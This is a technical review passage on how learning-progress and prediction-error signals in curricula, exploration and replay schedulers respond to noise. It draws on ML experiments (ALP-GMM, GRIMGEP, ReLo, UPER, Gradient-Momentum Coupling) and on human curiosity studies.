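A simpler design would keep a copy of the old dynamics model and compare its error with the new model's error on each observation. Hou and colleagues argue that this pointwise difference is unreliable because it can be negative even when the model has learned something. The old model may happen to fit particular observations better than the new one. Averaging over possible old errors is meant to remove these chance differences.

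Their proof requires that the new model fit the data less well than the best possible model, because otherwise no old model could fit better and the pointwise difference would never be negative. Trained networks do fall short of the best fit, so the problem is real. But the pointwise design also has an advantage, because it tests both models on the same noisy frame. If both predict the average frame, the noise cancels exactly. The error model's prediction doesn't cancel the noise in a particular frame, so the reward fluctuates around zero.

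The main theorem links the reward to information gain, here the distance between the model's beliefs about its parameters before and after it sees the data:

reward ≥ information gain / c

where c is a positive constant. The reward is zero when the information gain is zero, and under a further condition the reverse also holds. The theorem assumes independent bell-shaped noise of constant size. It also assumes that the probability of the data depends on the parameters only through the mean squared error, and it replaces that error with its logarithm.

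Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality proves less than that. It rules out a large information gain with a small reward, but a large reward can still come with little information gain. The theorem also averages over the parameters the model might have had, while the error model averages over errors that one model recently made. The theorem therefore motivates the design but doesn't guarantee how the running system will behave on noise, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

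The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image of a 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both kinds of transition fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent took about 400 steps, and until then it gave the random transitions a different reward, so an agent following those rewards would have favoured the random transitions for a time. A third method, which rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode, kept rewarding the random digits more throughout.

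The second was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, explored without outside reward. Hou and colleagues ran it ten times in each of three conditions: without noise, with random pixels on a wall in the middle room, and with a random photograph replacing the agent's view when it stood idle. Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both noisy conditions, 1,434 with the pixels and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, the method based on differences from earlier observations visited slightly more places than Learning Progress Monitoring, 1,276 against about 1,269. Averaged over the three conditions, Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,348 places, 7.6 percent more than the next best method. All the other methods did markedly worse with noise, especially when the agent's own action triggered it.

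The third experiment used three Atari games, each in its original form and in a version where idling triggered the random photographs. Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest score in four of the six cases. Noise lowered its score by 3.9 percent in Space Invaders and 4.7 percent in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3 percent in Ms. Pac-Man. A method that rewards a learned measure of distance between states scored best in the original Space Invaders but lost its entire score with noise. The other methods, including random network distillation, ensembles and the aleatoric mapping agent, all lost some performance.

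In a grid world where the agent could die in lava, Learning Progress Monitoring performed about as well as a plain prediction-error method, and both clearly outperformed the other methods. Learning Progress Monitoring has its largest advantage where the agent can trigger noise, which is also the case closest to a scheduler's situation.

### People with an unlearnable game

Psychologists have run similar experiments on people. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues analysed data from 382 people who played an online guessing game. Players guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked, then saw the answer. The monsters came from four families. Three families each had their own rule, which players could learn, and in the fourth the answer was random every time. After 15 practice guesses on each family, players made 250 more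 guesses on whichever families they chose.

The experimenters told one randomly chosen group to learn as much as possible for a test at the end. They told the other group to play however they liked. Players divided their guesses as follows:

| Rule for the monster's food | Told to learn (196 people) | Free to play (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature varies and decides | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features vary, one decides | 19.3% | 21.4% |
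| Two features decide together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people who were trying to learn spent the most time on the unlearnable family, about 92 of their 250 guesses. The others spent about a quarter of their time on it, as they would have if they had chosen at random. Nobody had told the players that one family was unlearnable, and an unsolved puzzle is worth some effort before a test, so the first group's choice wasn't necessarily a mistake about randomness.

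Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices using the share of recent guesses that were correct and the change in that share. A model with both quantities fitted better than a model with either alone for 71 percent of the people told to learn and 74 percent of the others. People who mainly sought low scores drifted towards the random family. Those who mainly followed progress drifted there less, and 64 percent of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those who sought low scores. But the researchers classified people by their choices in the same game, so the comparison does not show that following progress caused the better learning.

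The measure of progress is also noisy. It is the absolute difference between the share of correct guesses in the first five and the last five of a player's latest 15 attempts at a family. It averages about 0.25 on the random family, even though the player learns nothing there, and is close to zero on a mastered family. A player who followed the measure exactly would soon leave mastered families but could stay with the random one for a long time.

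Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer (2021), in *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, reanalysed 159 of the free players and fitted the length of each person's memory instead of fixing it at 15 attempts. They compared 16 models built from the success rate, the variance of the right-or-wrong feedback, and the change in each. The variance is essentially the learnability score p(1−p). The model that most often fitted best used all of these except the variance. This suggests that many people respond more to changes in their results than to a success rate near one half, although other models fitted best for many individuals.

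Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more learning progress there (*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*). The environments were noisy but learnable, so the study did not test whether people are attracted to pure noise.

Researchers also disagree about what progress means. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that progress could be calculated in several ways. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, favour using its absolute value because of results from machine learning, and want new experiments to distinguish between the alternatives.

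### People who keep changing the channel

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave people a task with a source of randomness much closer to the maze television, and people kept going back to it. Participants moved between pictures on a screen by clicking one of three disks. A path of six pictures led to a goal that paid money. At the fourth picture, one disk led to a random picture out of 50. From each of those, one disk led back to the path and the other two led to another random picture.

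The researchers recruited 63 people and analysed 57. Each had to reach a goal five times and knew that three goals existed, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. In practice, each person reached the same goal every time, but its value differed from person to person. Participants who had found the 4-franc goal had no financial reason to explore further, while those with the 2-franc goal could hope to find a more valuable one.

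During the first search, the share of time participants spent in the random part rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half to the second (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 20). In later rounds, people with less valuable goals spent a larger share of their time there. The correlation between goal value and this share was about −0.54 (interval −0.70 to −0.32). The 21 people with the 2-franc goal searched just as long in the fifth round as in the second, and some with the 4-franc goal still visited the random part.

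Poor memory doesn't easily explain this, because 30 of the 57 could draw the whole path to the goal afterwards. The analysis may even understate the attraction, because Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded four people as inattentive for taking more than three times their group's average number of steps. Three of those four had the 4-franc goal.

The researchers also simulated agents that sought surprise, information gain or novelty (pictures they had seen less often). The novelty-seeking agents matched people's choices best, followed by those seeking information gain. The random part stops attracting an agent that seeks information gain once the agent has learned how that part works. It attracts a novelty-seeking agent for much longer because visits are spread over 50 pictures, so each one remains rarer than the pictures on the path. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study of step-by-step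 decisions, had also found that novelty explained human exploration better than surprise.

The two main human experiments are compatible, because they used different kinds of noise. In Ten and colleagues' experiment, the random family gave unpredictable answers about a small set of monsters. In Modirshanechi and colleagues' experiment, the random part kept producing pictures that people had seldom seen. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that their experiment is more like flicking through channels or scrolling through social media than staring at static. In both experiments, people spent more time on noise when they had a reason to think there was something to find. These results suggest that scores that reward variety pose a separate risk in data selection. Garbled documents all differ from one another, so a novelty score could keep choosing them even if a progress score did not.

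### From televisions to training data

These experiments isolate the effect of the reward signal, which few studies of large models can do. The experimenter changes the reward or switches on the television while keeping the agent, the world and the training method the same. If exploration collapses under prediction error but continues under learning progress, the reward is the likely cause. The results agree with the algebra for loss and exact progress, and they also show that approximations to information gain can fail when the noise is varied enough.

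The noise in these experiments is easy to recognise. A photograph inserted into Space Invaders looks nothing like the game, and a network can learn that whatever follows the idle button is unpredictable, whereas a mislabeled preference pair looks like any other pair. The dynamics model in the MNIST experiment was also small, with about 3 million parameters, and no network can memorise static the way a large one memorises a wrong label. The fixed random labels in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* are closer to mislabeled preference data.

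Image errors also average over many pixels. If every value in a 160-by-120 colour frame is independent noise, the log error varies by less than 0.01 from frame to frame, so the reward for watching static is almost zero. A preference label is a single outcome, so its noise has nothing to average over. Suppose annotators choose answer A over B 70 percent of the time and the model already knows these odds. Its loss is 0.36 when the recorded label is A and 1.20 when it is B, for an average of 0.61. A reward computed as expected loss minus actual loss would then be 0.25 for an A label and −0.59 for a B label, even though the model has learned nothing from either. These rewards average out over many labels, but a scheduler that ranks single pairs by reward would give higher priority to those labelled A.

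A television wastes the agent's time but does no other harm, whereas a consistently wrong label could teach the agent to expect the goal in the wrong room.

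## Experiments with curricula that measure change in performance

A scheduler that follows learning progress has to estimate how fast the learner's results on each task are changing. Researchers have built such schedulers for arithmetic, simulated robots and video games, and several of their tests included tasks that the learner could never master. Most of those tasks were impossible, while fewer experiments used random outcomes, which are a harder test.

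### Estimating a slope from scores

In Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning, Matiisen and colleagues call the scheduler the teacher and the learner the student. The teacher has four versions, which estimate the slope of the student's scores in different ways:

- Online keeps a moving average of the change in score from one practice of a task to the next.
- Naive practises a task several times in a row and fits a straight line to the scores.
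- Window fits the line to each task's most recent scores, whenever they occurred, so it doesn't have to repeat a hopeless task.
- Sampling stores each task's recent changes, draws one of them at random for every task, and practises the task with the largest draw.

Matiisen and colleagues taught a network to add nine-digit numbers. When the curriculum controlled only the maximum length of the numbers, the versions that used the absolute value of the slope beat the best hand-made curriculum. When it controlled the length of each number separately, uniform sampling did surprisingly well. In Minecraft mazes of up to four rooms, an agent that trained only on the hardest maze made no progress, while one trained with the teacher did about as well as one trained with a hand-made curriculum.

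The student could learn every task in these tests, so they don't show how the four versions handle noise. The versions would probably differ. If a coin flip sets each score to 0 or 1, the score rises by a full point a quarter of the time, which is a larger change than any gradual improvement produces. Sampling would often choose such a task, whereas a line fitted to many flips is nearly flat.

Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, dealt with tasks that vary continuously, such as tracks whose obstacles can have any height and spacing. The learner almost never meets the same task twice, so there is no list of earlier scores to compare. Their scheduler, ALP-GMM, works as follows:

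- After each attempt, it searches the whole history for the earlier attempt with the most similar settings.
- It records the absolute difference between the two rewards as the learning progress for those settings.
- After every 250 attempts, it fits a mixture of two to ten bell-shaped clusters to the latest settings and their progress values.
- It draws new settings from a cluster chosen in proportion to its average progress, except that 20 percent of draws are random.

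Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a smoother estimate in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021). Their agent had five minutes to obtain a named Minecraft item, such as a stone axe or a diamond. For each item, the scheduler kept two moving averages of the success rate, a fast one and a slow one made by averaging the fast one again. Learning progress was the absolute difference between the two. Kanitscheider and colleagues call this measure bidirectional because it responds to both rises and falls in the success rate.

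They cared more about obtaining a new item occasionally than about perfecting a familiar one, so they transformed both averages before subtracting:

f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1)

A rise from 10 to 20 percent is worth 0.19, and a rise from 60 to 70 percent is worth 0.02. The scheduler then drew mostly from the items with the highest scores.

Schedulers of this kind are still in use. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a walking robot with a curriculum based on the change in average reward between two consecutive evaluations.

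### Tasks that cannot be done

Portelas and colleagues tested ALP-GMM on a simulated walker that had to cross tracks with stumps. They raised the maximum stump height in the training pool from 3 to 4 and then to 5, but kept the test tracks the same. Each increase added training tracks that the walker could not cross. The table gives the average percentage of test tracks mastered after 20 million steps, over 32 runs per condition.

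| Scheduler | Stumps up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Points lost from 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 39.6 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 5.3 |
| Covar-GMM | 33.3 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| RIAC | 32.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 11.6 |
| Random | 18.2 | 17.4 | 12.6 | 5.6 |

Random sampling lost 5.6 points, presumably because it drew fewer tracks the walker could learn. ALP-GMM lost about the same, so the impossible tracks hurt it no more than they hurt a scheduler with no progress signal. The other two schedulers also follow progress but lost about twice as much, so how a scheduler estimates progress matters as much as whether it uses progress. RIAC divides the settings into boxes and compares old with new rewards in each box, while Covar-GMM detects only rising rewards among recent attempts.

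Portelas and colleagues treat the lack of a statistically significant drop for ALP-GMM (p = 0.12) as a sign of robustness. This is weak evidence, because results varied so widely between runs that they are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about 12 points.

*TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for such schedulers that includes a much harder environment called Parkour. Most of its tracks are impossible for any given robot, and the possible ones are not grouped together. The best schedulers in Parkour, including ALP-GMM, needed no advance information about difficulty. However, no scheduler taught a climbing robot to master more than 1 percent of its test tracks, although the robot could learn to climb when the experimenters restricted training to a suitable set of tracks. A progress signal can steer a scheduler away from impossible tasks only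 once the learner is improving on other tasks, because until then possible and impossible tasks alike show no progress.

Kanitscheider and colleagues accidentally included impossible tasks in their Minecraft study. They meant to use 107 items but later found six more on their list that the agent could not obtain. The success rate on these six stayed at zero, so there was no change in performance to make the scheduler favour them. With the full method, the agent learned to obtain 82 items, compared with 17 under uniform sampling alone. Most of this gain came from a reward for collecting unfamiliar items, which raised the total under uniform sampling to about 70. The curriculum added about 12 more. Each figure comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

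### A television among the goals

In *GRIMGEP*, Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020) deliberately included television images in an agent's pool of possible goals. The agent explored three rooms in a simulated 3D world. For each goal, it chose an image it had seen earlier and tried to see it again. One of its actions turned on a television that showed random photographs from a set of 50,000. The agent couldn't control which photograph appeared, so a goal that showed a particular one was almost impossible to reach.

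The experiments used two existing goal samplers that favour novel images. A count-based sampler favours images whose rough colour pattern is rare, and Skew-Fit favours images to which a learned model assigns low probability. GRIMGEP adds a step before either sampler. It clusters the images using a pretrained object-recognition network and compares the agent's average results in the older and newer halves of each cluster's recent history. It makes 80 percent of its cluster choices according to the absolute difference between these averages and spreads the other 20 percent evenly across clusters. The novelty sampler then picks a goal from the chosen cluster.

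The table shows the share of goals that depicted the switched-on television and the final performance on 20 test goals without it. Performance ranges from 0 to 1 and measures whether the agent ended up looking at the right objects. Each figure is an average over 15 runs.

| Goal sampler | Television goals, alone | Television goals, with GRIMGEP | Performance, alone | Performance, with GRIMGEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
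| Count-based | 79.6% | 10.1% | 0.147 | 0.477 |
| Skew-Fit, weak novelty preference | 45.0% | 10.1% | 0.332 | 0.516 |
| Skew-Fit, strong novelty preference | 23.2% | 14.6% | 0.369 | 0.537 |

The novelty samplers over-sampled the television and the agent learned less, which is good evidence for both parts of the noisy-TV worry. The agent's performance also fell during training as it forgot goals it had already mastered. Skew-Fit with a strong novelty preference eventually stopped over-sampling the television, but Kovač and colleagues found that the early over-sampling still hurt its performance.

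The evidence that learning progress solved the problem is weaker. Kovač and colleagues also ran a version of the count-based sampler that ignored progress and chose clusters uniformly, and it did not over-sample the television either. Clustering the images was enough, because the many different photographs no longer each counted as new. Learning progress instead helped the agent move on to the other rooms and perform better. Without it, the agent kept practising views of a clock near its starting point.

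### Outcomes that stay random

Kanitscheider and colleagues give a Minecraft example of a task that is partly random. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20 percent of the time, its success rate can't exceed 20 percent, even after it has learned the task perfectly. A scheduler that selects tasks with medium success rates might keep choosing this one, even though exact learning progress would by then be zero. Kanitscheider and colleagues object for a similar reason to ranking tasks by regret, the gap between the best known result and the average one.

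ALP-GMM can record progress on a task where the learner isn't improving, because it compares single attempts. Two attempts at a task with a constant success rate p give different results with probability 2p(1−p), which is twice the learnability score. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, this is also the average progress that ALP-GMM records. A fair coin flip therefore gets 0.50, while a task on which the learner has improved from 30 to 40 percent gets 0.46. Fitting clusters to many such values does not help, because ALP-GMM has already taken the absolute value of each difference, so gains and losses can't cancel out. The stump experiment did not reveal this weakness because a walker that faces an impossible stump tends to fail in a similar way each time.

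The Minecraft scheduler averages before it subtracts, which is safer, but its transformation f is steepest at low success rates, so it magnifies measurement error there along with real improvement. For the same number of attempts, chance fluctuations produce about three times as much apparent progress on the jungle planks, with their 20 percent ceiling, as on a fair coin. Kanitscheider and colleagues note that a task without progress still scores zero after the transformation, which is true only if the success rate is measured without noise.

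### Four groups with known noise

*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* provides the most controlled comparison of signals on random outcomes. In the image-classification test with changing targets, the four groups carry 0, 50, 67 and 75 percent label noise. A small network chooses the group for each training sample. It is rewarded with the signal under test, plus a bonus for spreading its choices evenly. The experimenters compared uniform sampling with five signals:

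- the prediction error;
- the squared gradient norm at the network's output;
- the squared gradient norm over all of the network's parameters;
- the absolute change in a group's average loss between two passes, divided by the number of samples the group received;
- gradient-momentum coupling itself.

The last signal is

score = (1/√d) × sum over all d parameters of |g × m / s|

where g is the sample's gradient for one parameter, m is the running average of earlier gradients for that parameter, and s is a scale that keeps parameters with large gradients from dominating. A sample scores high if it pushes hard on parameters that have recently been moving in a steady direction. The absolute value means that pushing against that direction also counts.

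Raw signals differ greatly in size, and a large one would outweigh the bonus for spreading choices evenly. The experimenters so rescaled every signal during the first tenth of training, then fixed the scale so that a signal could still fade as learning slowed. They ran each method 20 times on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table shows the area under the loss curve, measured on equal numbers of samples from each group or class, relative to 1.00 for uniform sampling. Lower is better.

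| Signal | Changing targets, digits | Changing targets, photographs | Fixed targets, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prediction error | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| Gradient norm at the output | 1.13 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Gradient norm over all parameters | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Change in loss | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Gradient-momentum coupling | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

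The curriculum based on prediction error gave most of the extra samples to the noisiest group, as the algebra implies, and so did the one based on the output gradient. Once the network has learned the label probabilities, the average squared norm of the output gradient is 1 − 1/k for a group with k equally likely labels, which gives 0, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75 for the four groups. These values equal the noise levels, so this signal ranks the groups by randomness. Using the gradient over all parameters did less damage. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* suggests this is because the effect of a noisy label weakens as it passes back through the network.

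The figure of 1.23 understates the harm. No method can push the average loss in this test below about 0.79, the average entropy of the four groups' labels. The extra 23 percent therefore comes entirely from the part of the loss that training can reduce, so that part is more than 23 percent higher.

The change in loss, the only ordinary learning-progress signal in the comparison, stayed close to uniform sampling under noise. But the scheduler's choices swung back and forth, and with fixed targets, loss was 14 percent higher than with uniform sampling. Dividing by the number of samples probably causes part of this instability. If a group receives few samples, its average loss becomes noisier and the divisor smaller, so its score jumps and the scheduler returns to it. This also pushes the choices back towards uniform sampling, so the good result under noise may not come only from measuring progress.

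Gradient-momentum coupling was steadier, although it slightly favoured the noisy groups once the network had learned the clean one, because the clean group's gradients had nearly vanished while the noisy groups still produced large ones. With fixed targets, it did not beat uniform sampling on the photographs. It did on the digits, with a score of 0.96, but prediction error did better at 0.92 (lower is better). The signal that was fastest on learnable data was among the worst on noisy data, so a developer who tests schedulers only on clean data could choose the wrong one.

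A variant of the method measured only the angle between a sample's gradient and the running average. Both vectors become tiny near the end of learning, but the angle between them does not shrink, so the variant kept producing a strong signal from leftover noise. Its loss area on the photographs was 1.78 with changing targets and 4.64 with fixed ones.

All of the noise results concern labels that change at every visit. A fixed wrong label produces a steady gradient until the network has memorised it, so averaging gradients would not remove its effect. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* treats this inability to detect memorisation as a limit of any such signal rather than a flaw in its own method.

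The second part of the study moved from image labels to exploration in MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds. The agent had to pass through two, three, four or six rooms to reach a reward, and it could see only a small area in front of it. When it turned, it saw things that had been out of view, which its model could not predict. Turning therefore had the same effect as a small noisy TV, even though nothing in the rooms was random.

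The experimenters compared three agents over 50 runs for each number of rooms: one with no curiosity reward, one rewarded for prediction error, and one rewarded with the gradient-momentum score from the same prediction model. The prediction-error agent turned more and moved forward less. In the six-room world, it spent the great majority of its steps turning and did barely better than the agent with no curiosity reward. The gradient-momentum agent still reached the goal there. The extra computation reduced speed only slightly, from about 2,600 steps per second to 2,500. The experimenters did not test a loss-based progress signal in these rooms, so the results don't show whether ordinary learning progress would have worked as well.

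### Mastered tasks and tasks out of reach

Curricula that follow learning progress can waste practice even when the task pool contains no noise. Willems, Lahlou and Bengio (2020), in *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning*, trained an agent on three tasks of increasing difficulty, each requiring it to unlock a door or pick up a box behind one. They used a simplified version of the Window method that sampled tasks in proportion to the absolute slope of their learning curves.

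Early in training, before the agent had succeeded at any task, 66 percent of its practice went to the two harder tasks. All three slopes were zero, so the scheduler sampled uniformly, which gives two of the three tasks about that share. Later, the agent had mastered the first two tasks but still spent 90 percent of its practice on them. The success rate on a mastered task is rarely perfect, so it varies from window to window. At a success rate of 95 percent, two windows of 16 attempts differ by about 0.06 on average. This difference is small, but the measured progress on a third task that has never produced a success is exactly zero. A scheduler that samples in proportion to progress therefore gives nearly all practice to the mastered tasks.

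Willems and colleagues propose to replace progress with a mastering rate:

mastering rate = (recent average − lowest average so far) / (highest average so far − lowest average so far)

The developer also supplies a chart of each task's prerequisites and rough estimates of the lowest and highest possible results. The scheduler favours tasks whose prerequisites have a high mastering rate but whose own rate is not yet high. It still gives some weight to the slope in case the estimate of the highest result was too low.

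On a six-task curriculum in which the agent had to find a key and fetch a ball from a locked room, the agent's median return with the progress-based scheduler was near zero on the three hardest tasks after 10 million steps. With the mastering-rate scheduler, the lower-quartile return was above 0.8 after 6 million steps. On another six-task curriculum, the agent learned almost nothing with the progress-based scheduler, while the best quarter of runs with the mastering-rate scheduler had returns above 0.7 on five of the tasks.

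Willems and colleagues did not include noisy tasks, and their remedy for flat scores, a prerequisite chart, would probably handle them badly. Suppose a coin decides success on one task and the scheduler averages the last ten attempts. Over a few thousand attempts, the average will come close to both 0 and 1, so the mastering rate will hover around one half. The scheduler would treat the task as permanently half learned and keep practising it. It would also hold back every task that depends on it. The published settings raise the mastering rate of the weakest prerequisite to the sixth power, which would cut the weight of those tasks to about a twentieth on average. The curriculum therefore depends on every early task being learnable.

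Ignoring falls in performance would be a poor way to avoid fluctuating scores, because the agent can forget what it has learned. Kanitscheider and colleagues tested a version of their Minecraft scheduler that responded only to improvement. It reached 79 items at its best, but the agent went through repeated cycles of forgetting. When the agent improved at one item found on the surface, the scheduler assigned that item more often, which also improved the agent's results on other surface items. Meanwhile, the agent forgot how to obtain items underground. The bidirectional version also responded to declines, and needed only occasional practice to prevent them. Developers have to weigh this benefit of absolute learning progress against its tendency to favor noisy tasks.

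### What a task's own progress leaves out

Pappalardo and colleagues ask when it is best to practise the task with the most expected progress, assuming that the scheduler could estimate this perfectly. They give three conditions that are together sufficient: all tasks matter equally, practice on one task has no immediate effect on the others, and practice does not change how much the learner can gain from later training. Neural networks usually break the second condition because they use the same parameters for every task. The third condition is also false, and curricula exist largely because practice does change how much the learner can gain from later training.

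The full value of practising a task is the sum of the progress on that task, the progress it causes on other tasks, and its effect on later training, each weighted by how much the tasks matter. A progress signal for a single task measures only the first of these, so it can undervalue a task that prepares the model for others but whose own score has stopped changing. It would also miss any damage that practice on mislabeled data does to the rest of the model, as long as the score on that data keeps rising.

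To estimate the missing parts, Pappalardo and colleagues asked a language model before training which tasks would help the agent learn others and what the agent should be able to do before attempting each one. They tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with five runs per method. When only one goal counted, the combined method reached success rates of 44 percent on finding a dungeon, 17 percent on collecting 64 pieces of wood and 79 percent on placing a furnace. The scheduler that used only absolute learning progress reached 2, 0 and 0 percent. However, that scheduler was at a disadvantage because it multiplied each goal's progress by the goal's importance, which was zero for everything except the target, so it could not favor goals that would help the agent reach the target over other non-target goals.

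When all 256 goals counted equally, which is a fairer comparison, learning progress alone beat both uniform sampling and a preference for medium difficulty. The language model's advice sped up early learning but made little difference to the final result, unless the agent could use skills from one goal as building blocks for another. In that case, average success rose from 25.5 to 31.3 percent.

The pool contained no goals with random outcomes, and the added guidance could create a new weakness. Ten percent of the draws go to goals that the agent mostly fails but that the language model predicts it is ready for. If a faulty checker rejected every attempt at such a goal, ordinary learning progress would be zero and would give the scheduler no reason to choose it. The guidance would still favor the goal, and more strongly as the agent mastered the skills that should have been enough to achieve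 it.

### The cost of a steady estimate

In these experiments, progress signals resisted noise best when they averaged many results before comparing them. Kanitscheider and colleagues work out how much averaging a good estimate needs. Suppose a scheduler compares the average of n attempts now with the average of n attempts a time Δt ago. The expected squared error in the slope is approximately

2σ²/(nΔt²) + c²Δt²/4

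where σ² is the variance of a single result and c is the curvature of the learning curve. The first term is chance error, which shrinks as the interval grows. The second is the error from using old data, which grows with the interval. The best interval is (8σ²/(nc²))^(1/4), and even at this interval it takes 16 times as many attempts to halve the typical error.

The Minecraft scheduler tracked only 113 items, so it could average over many attempts at each. Its averages covered about 1,250 training steps, or 21 million frames of play. An attempt lasted at most 1,500 frames, so this comes to at least 14,000 attempts, or more than 120 per item if the scheduler sampled the items evenly. The other successful tests also tracked few things, such as four groups of images or a modest number of clusters.

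If the same 14,000 attempts were spread over 10,000 separate questions, each question would get one or two, so a scheduler that scored every question would compare single attempts, as ALP-GMM does. The scheduler could group similar questions, as GRIMGEP does with images, but it would then miss a single bad question in a good group.

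## Experiments with samplers that use error in place of progress

A learner may meet a given stored experience, game level or labelled image only a few times, which is too few to estimate how fast its error on that item is falling. Samplers that choose among individual items therefore mostly use the learner's current error, on the assumption that a large error means there is a lot left to learn. The best-known tests of this assumption under added noise are from 2021 and 2022 and used small networks. Newer tests cover simulated robots, Atari games and the pretraining of language models.

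### Replay of past experience

Many reinforcement-learning agents store their experience in a buffer and train on it repeatedly. Each entry, called a transition, records a situation, the agent's action, the reward and the next situation. The agent also estimates the value of each action, meaning the total future reward it expects. The temporal-difference error compares this estimate with what happened next:

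error = reward + discount × estimated value of the next situation − estimated value of the action

Prioritised experience replay, which Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2016, draws transitions with a probability proportional to the size of their temporal-difference error raised to a power α. Setting α to zero gives uniform sampling. If the reward is random, an agent that knows the average reward exactly still has an error equal to the difference between that average and the reward it received.

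The method partly guards against noise by multiplying each update by a weight of (N × P)^−β, where N is the number of stored transitions and P is the probability of drawing this one. With β = 1, a transition drawn ten times as often as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much each time, so the average update is the same as under uniform sampling, although noisy transitions still take up room in the batches. Developers often set β to 0.5 or raise it gradually from 0.4 to 1, so the correction is incomplete for much of the training.

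*Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (Sujit, Nath and colleagues, 2022) tested the problem in a 7-by-7 grid. The agent started in one corner and earned a reward of 2 in the opposite corner, while one state near the centre gave a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5. Over 50 runs, prioritised replay sampled the random state and its neighbours very often, and the agent failed to solve the task with the limited experience it had. Uniform replay did not over-sample the random state and performed better. Every method would eventually find the goal, so the harm was a delay.

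The proposed fix, ReLo, adapts reducible loss to replay. A reinforcement-learning agent has no held-out data for training a reference model, so ReLo uses the target network, a lagging copy of the agent's value network that many algorithms already keep for stability. The priority is the current network's loss minus the target network's loss, with negative values set to zero and a small constant added. On a random reward, both networks have about the same loss, so the priority is small.

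Replacing the reference model with the target network changes what the score means, because a reference model has learned from other data, while the target network is an earlier version of the same learner. Current loss minus earlier loss is learning progress with its sign reversed. A transition scores high if the network now fits it worse than it did recently, and close to zero if the network has just learned it. ReLo therefore comes closer to detecting forgetting than to measuring what the network could still learn. It also gives every new transition the maximum priority, so the agent trains on fresh experience regardless of this score.

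In standard benchmarks, ReLo beat both uniform and prioritised replay on six of nine simulated control tasks. On three other robot tasks, prioritised replay lowered the agent's performance and ReLo did not. Sujit and colleagues did not count noisy transitions in these benchmarks, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding noise.

### Dividing by the noise

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, compare prioritised replay directly to the noisy television. Their method, UPER, keeps the replay algorithm and changes only the priority:

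priority = ½ log(1 + epistemic uncertainty / aleatoric uncertainty)

The formula comes from the problem of estimating the average of a normally distributed quantity. If uncertainty about the average has variance E and each observation has noise of variance A, one observation reduces the entropy of the estimator's belief by exactly ½ log(1 + E/A). With E = 1, an observation reduces entropy by 2.3 when its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but by only 0.1 when the standard deviation is 2.1. Observations can therefore differ in value even when the initial uncertainty is the same, because noisier ones remove less of it. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues tried using epistemic uncertainty alone as the priority and got unsatisfactory results.

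The method estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of predictors, each of which predicts a whole distribution of future rewards. The aleatoric estimate is the spread of the ensemble's average distribution. The epistemic estimate is the disagreement among the predictors plus the squared distance between their average prediction and the observed target. The squared distance is included because the predictors can agree and still be wrong.

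That term also reintroduces some noise. The observed target is a single random draw, so its squared distance from even a perfect prediction averages A. If the noise is Gaussian and all the predictors make that perfect prediction, the priority averages about 0.27 regardless of the size of the noise. UPER therefore stops favoring the noisiest transitions, but it still gives pure noise a priority above zero.

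The first test was a slot machine with five arms. Each arm paid 2 on average, with standard deviations ranging from 0.1 to 2.1, and the agent had to learn the averages. Once it has learned them, its average error on each arm is proportional to the arm's standard deviation. A sampler that chose arms in exact proportion to these errors would pick the noisiest arm 38 percent of the time and the steadiest 2 percent. In the experiment, prioritised replay did over-sample the noisy arms, and its estimates were less accurate than UPER's. UPER did about as well as a sampler given the true distance between each estimate and the arm's actual average.

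The second test was a maze with random rewards near the start and a larger, fixed reward at the end. Prioritised replay again over-sampled the noisy states, but this time the agent learned faster than with uniform replay. UPER was faster still. Uniform replay mostly drew early steps, because those fill the buffer first. Prioritised replay also wasted samples, but fewer of them. An agent that over-samples noise can therefore still learn faster than it would with another sampler, depending on what that sampler would have drawn.

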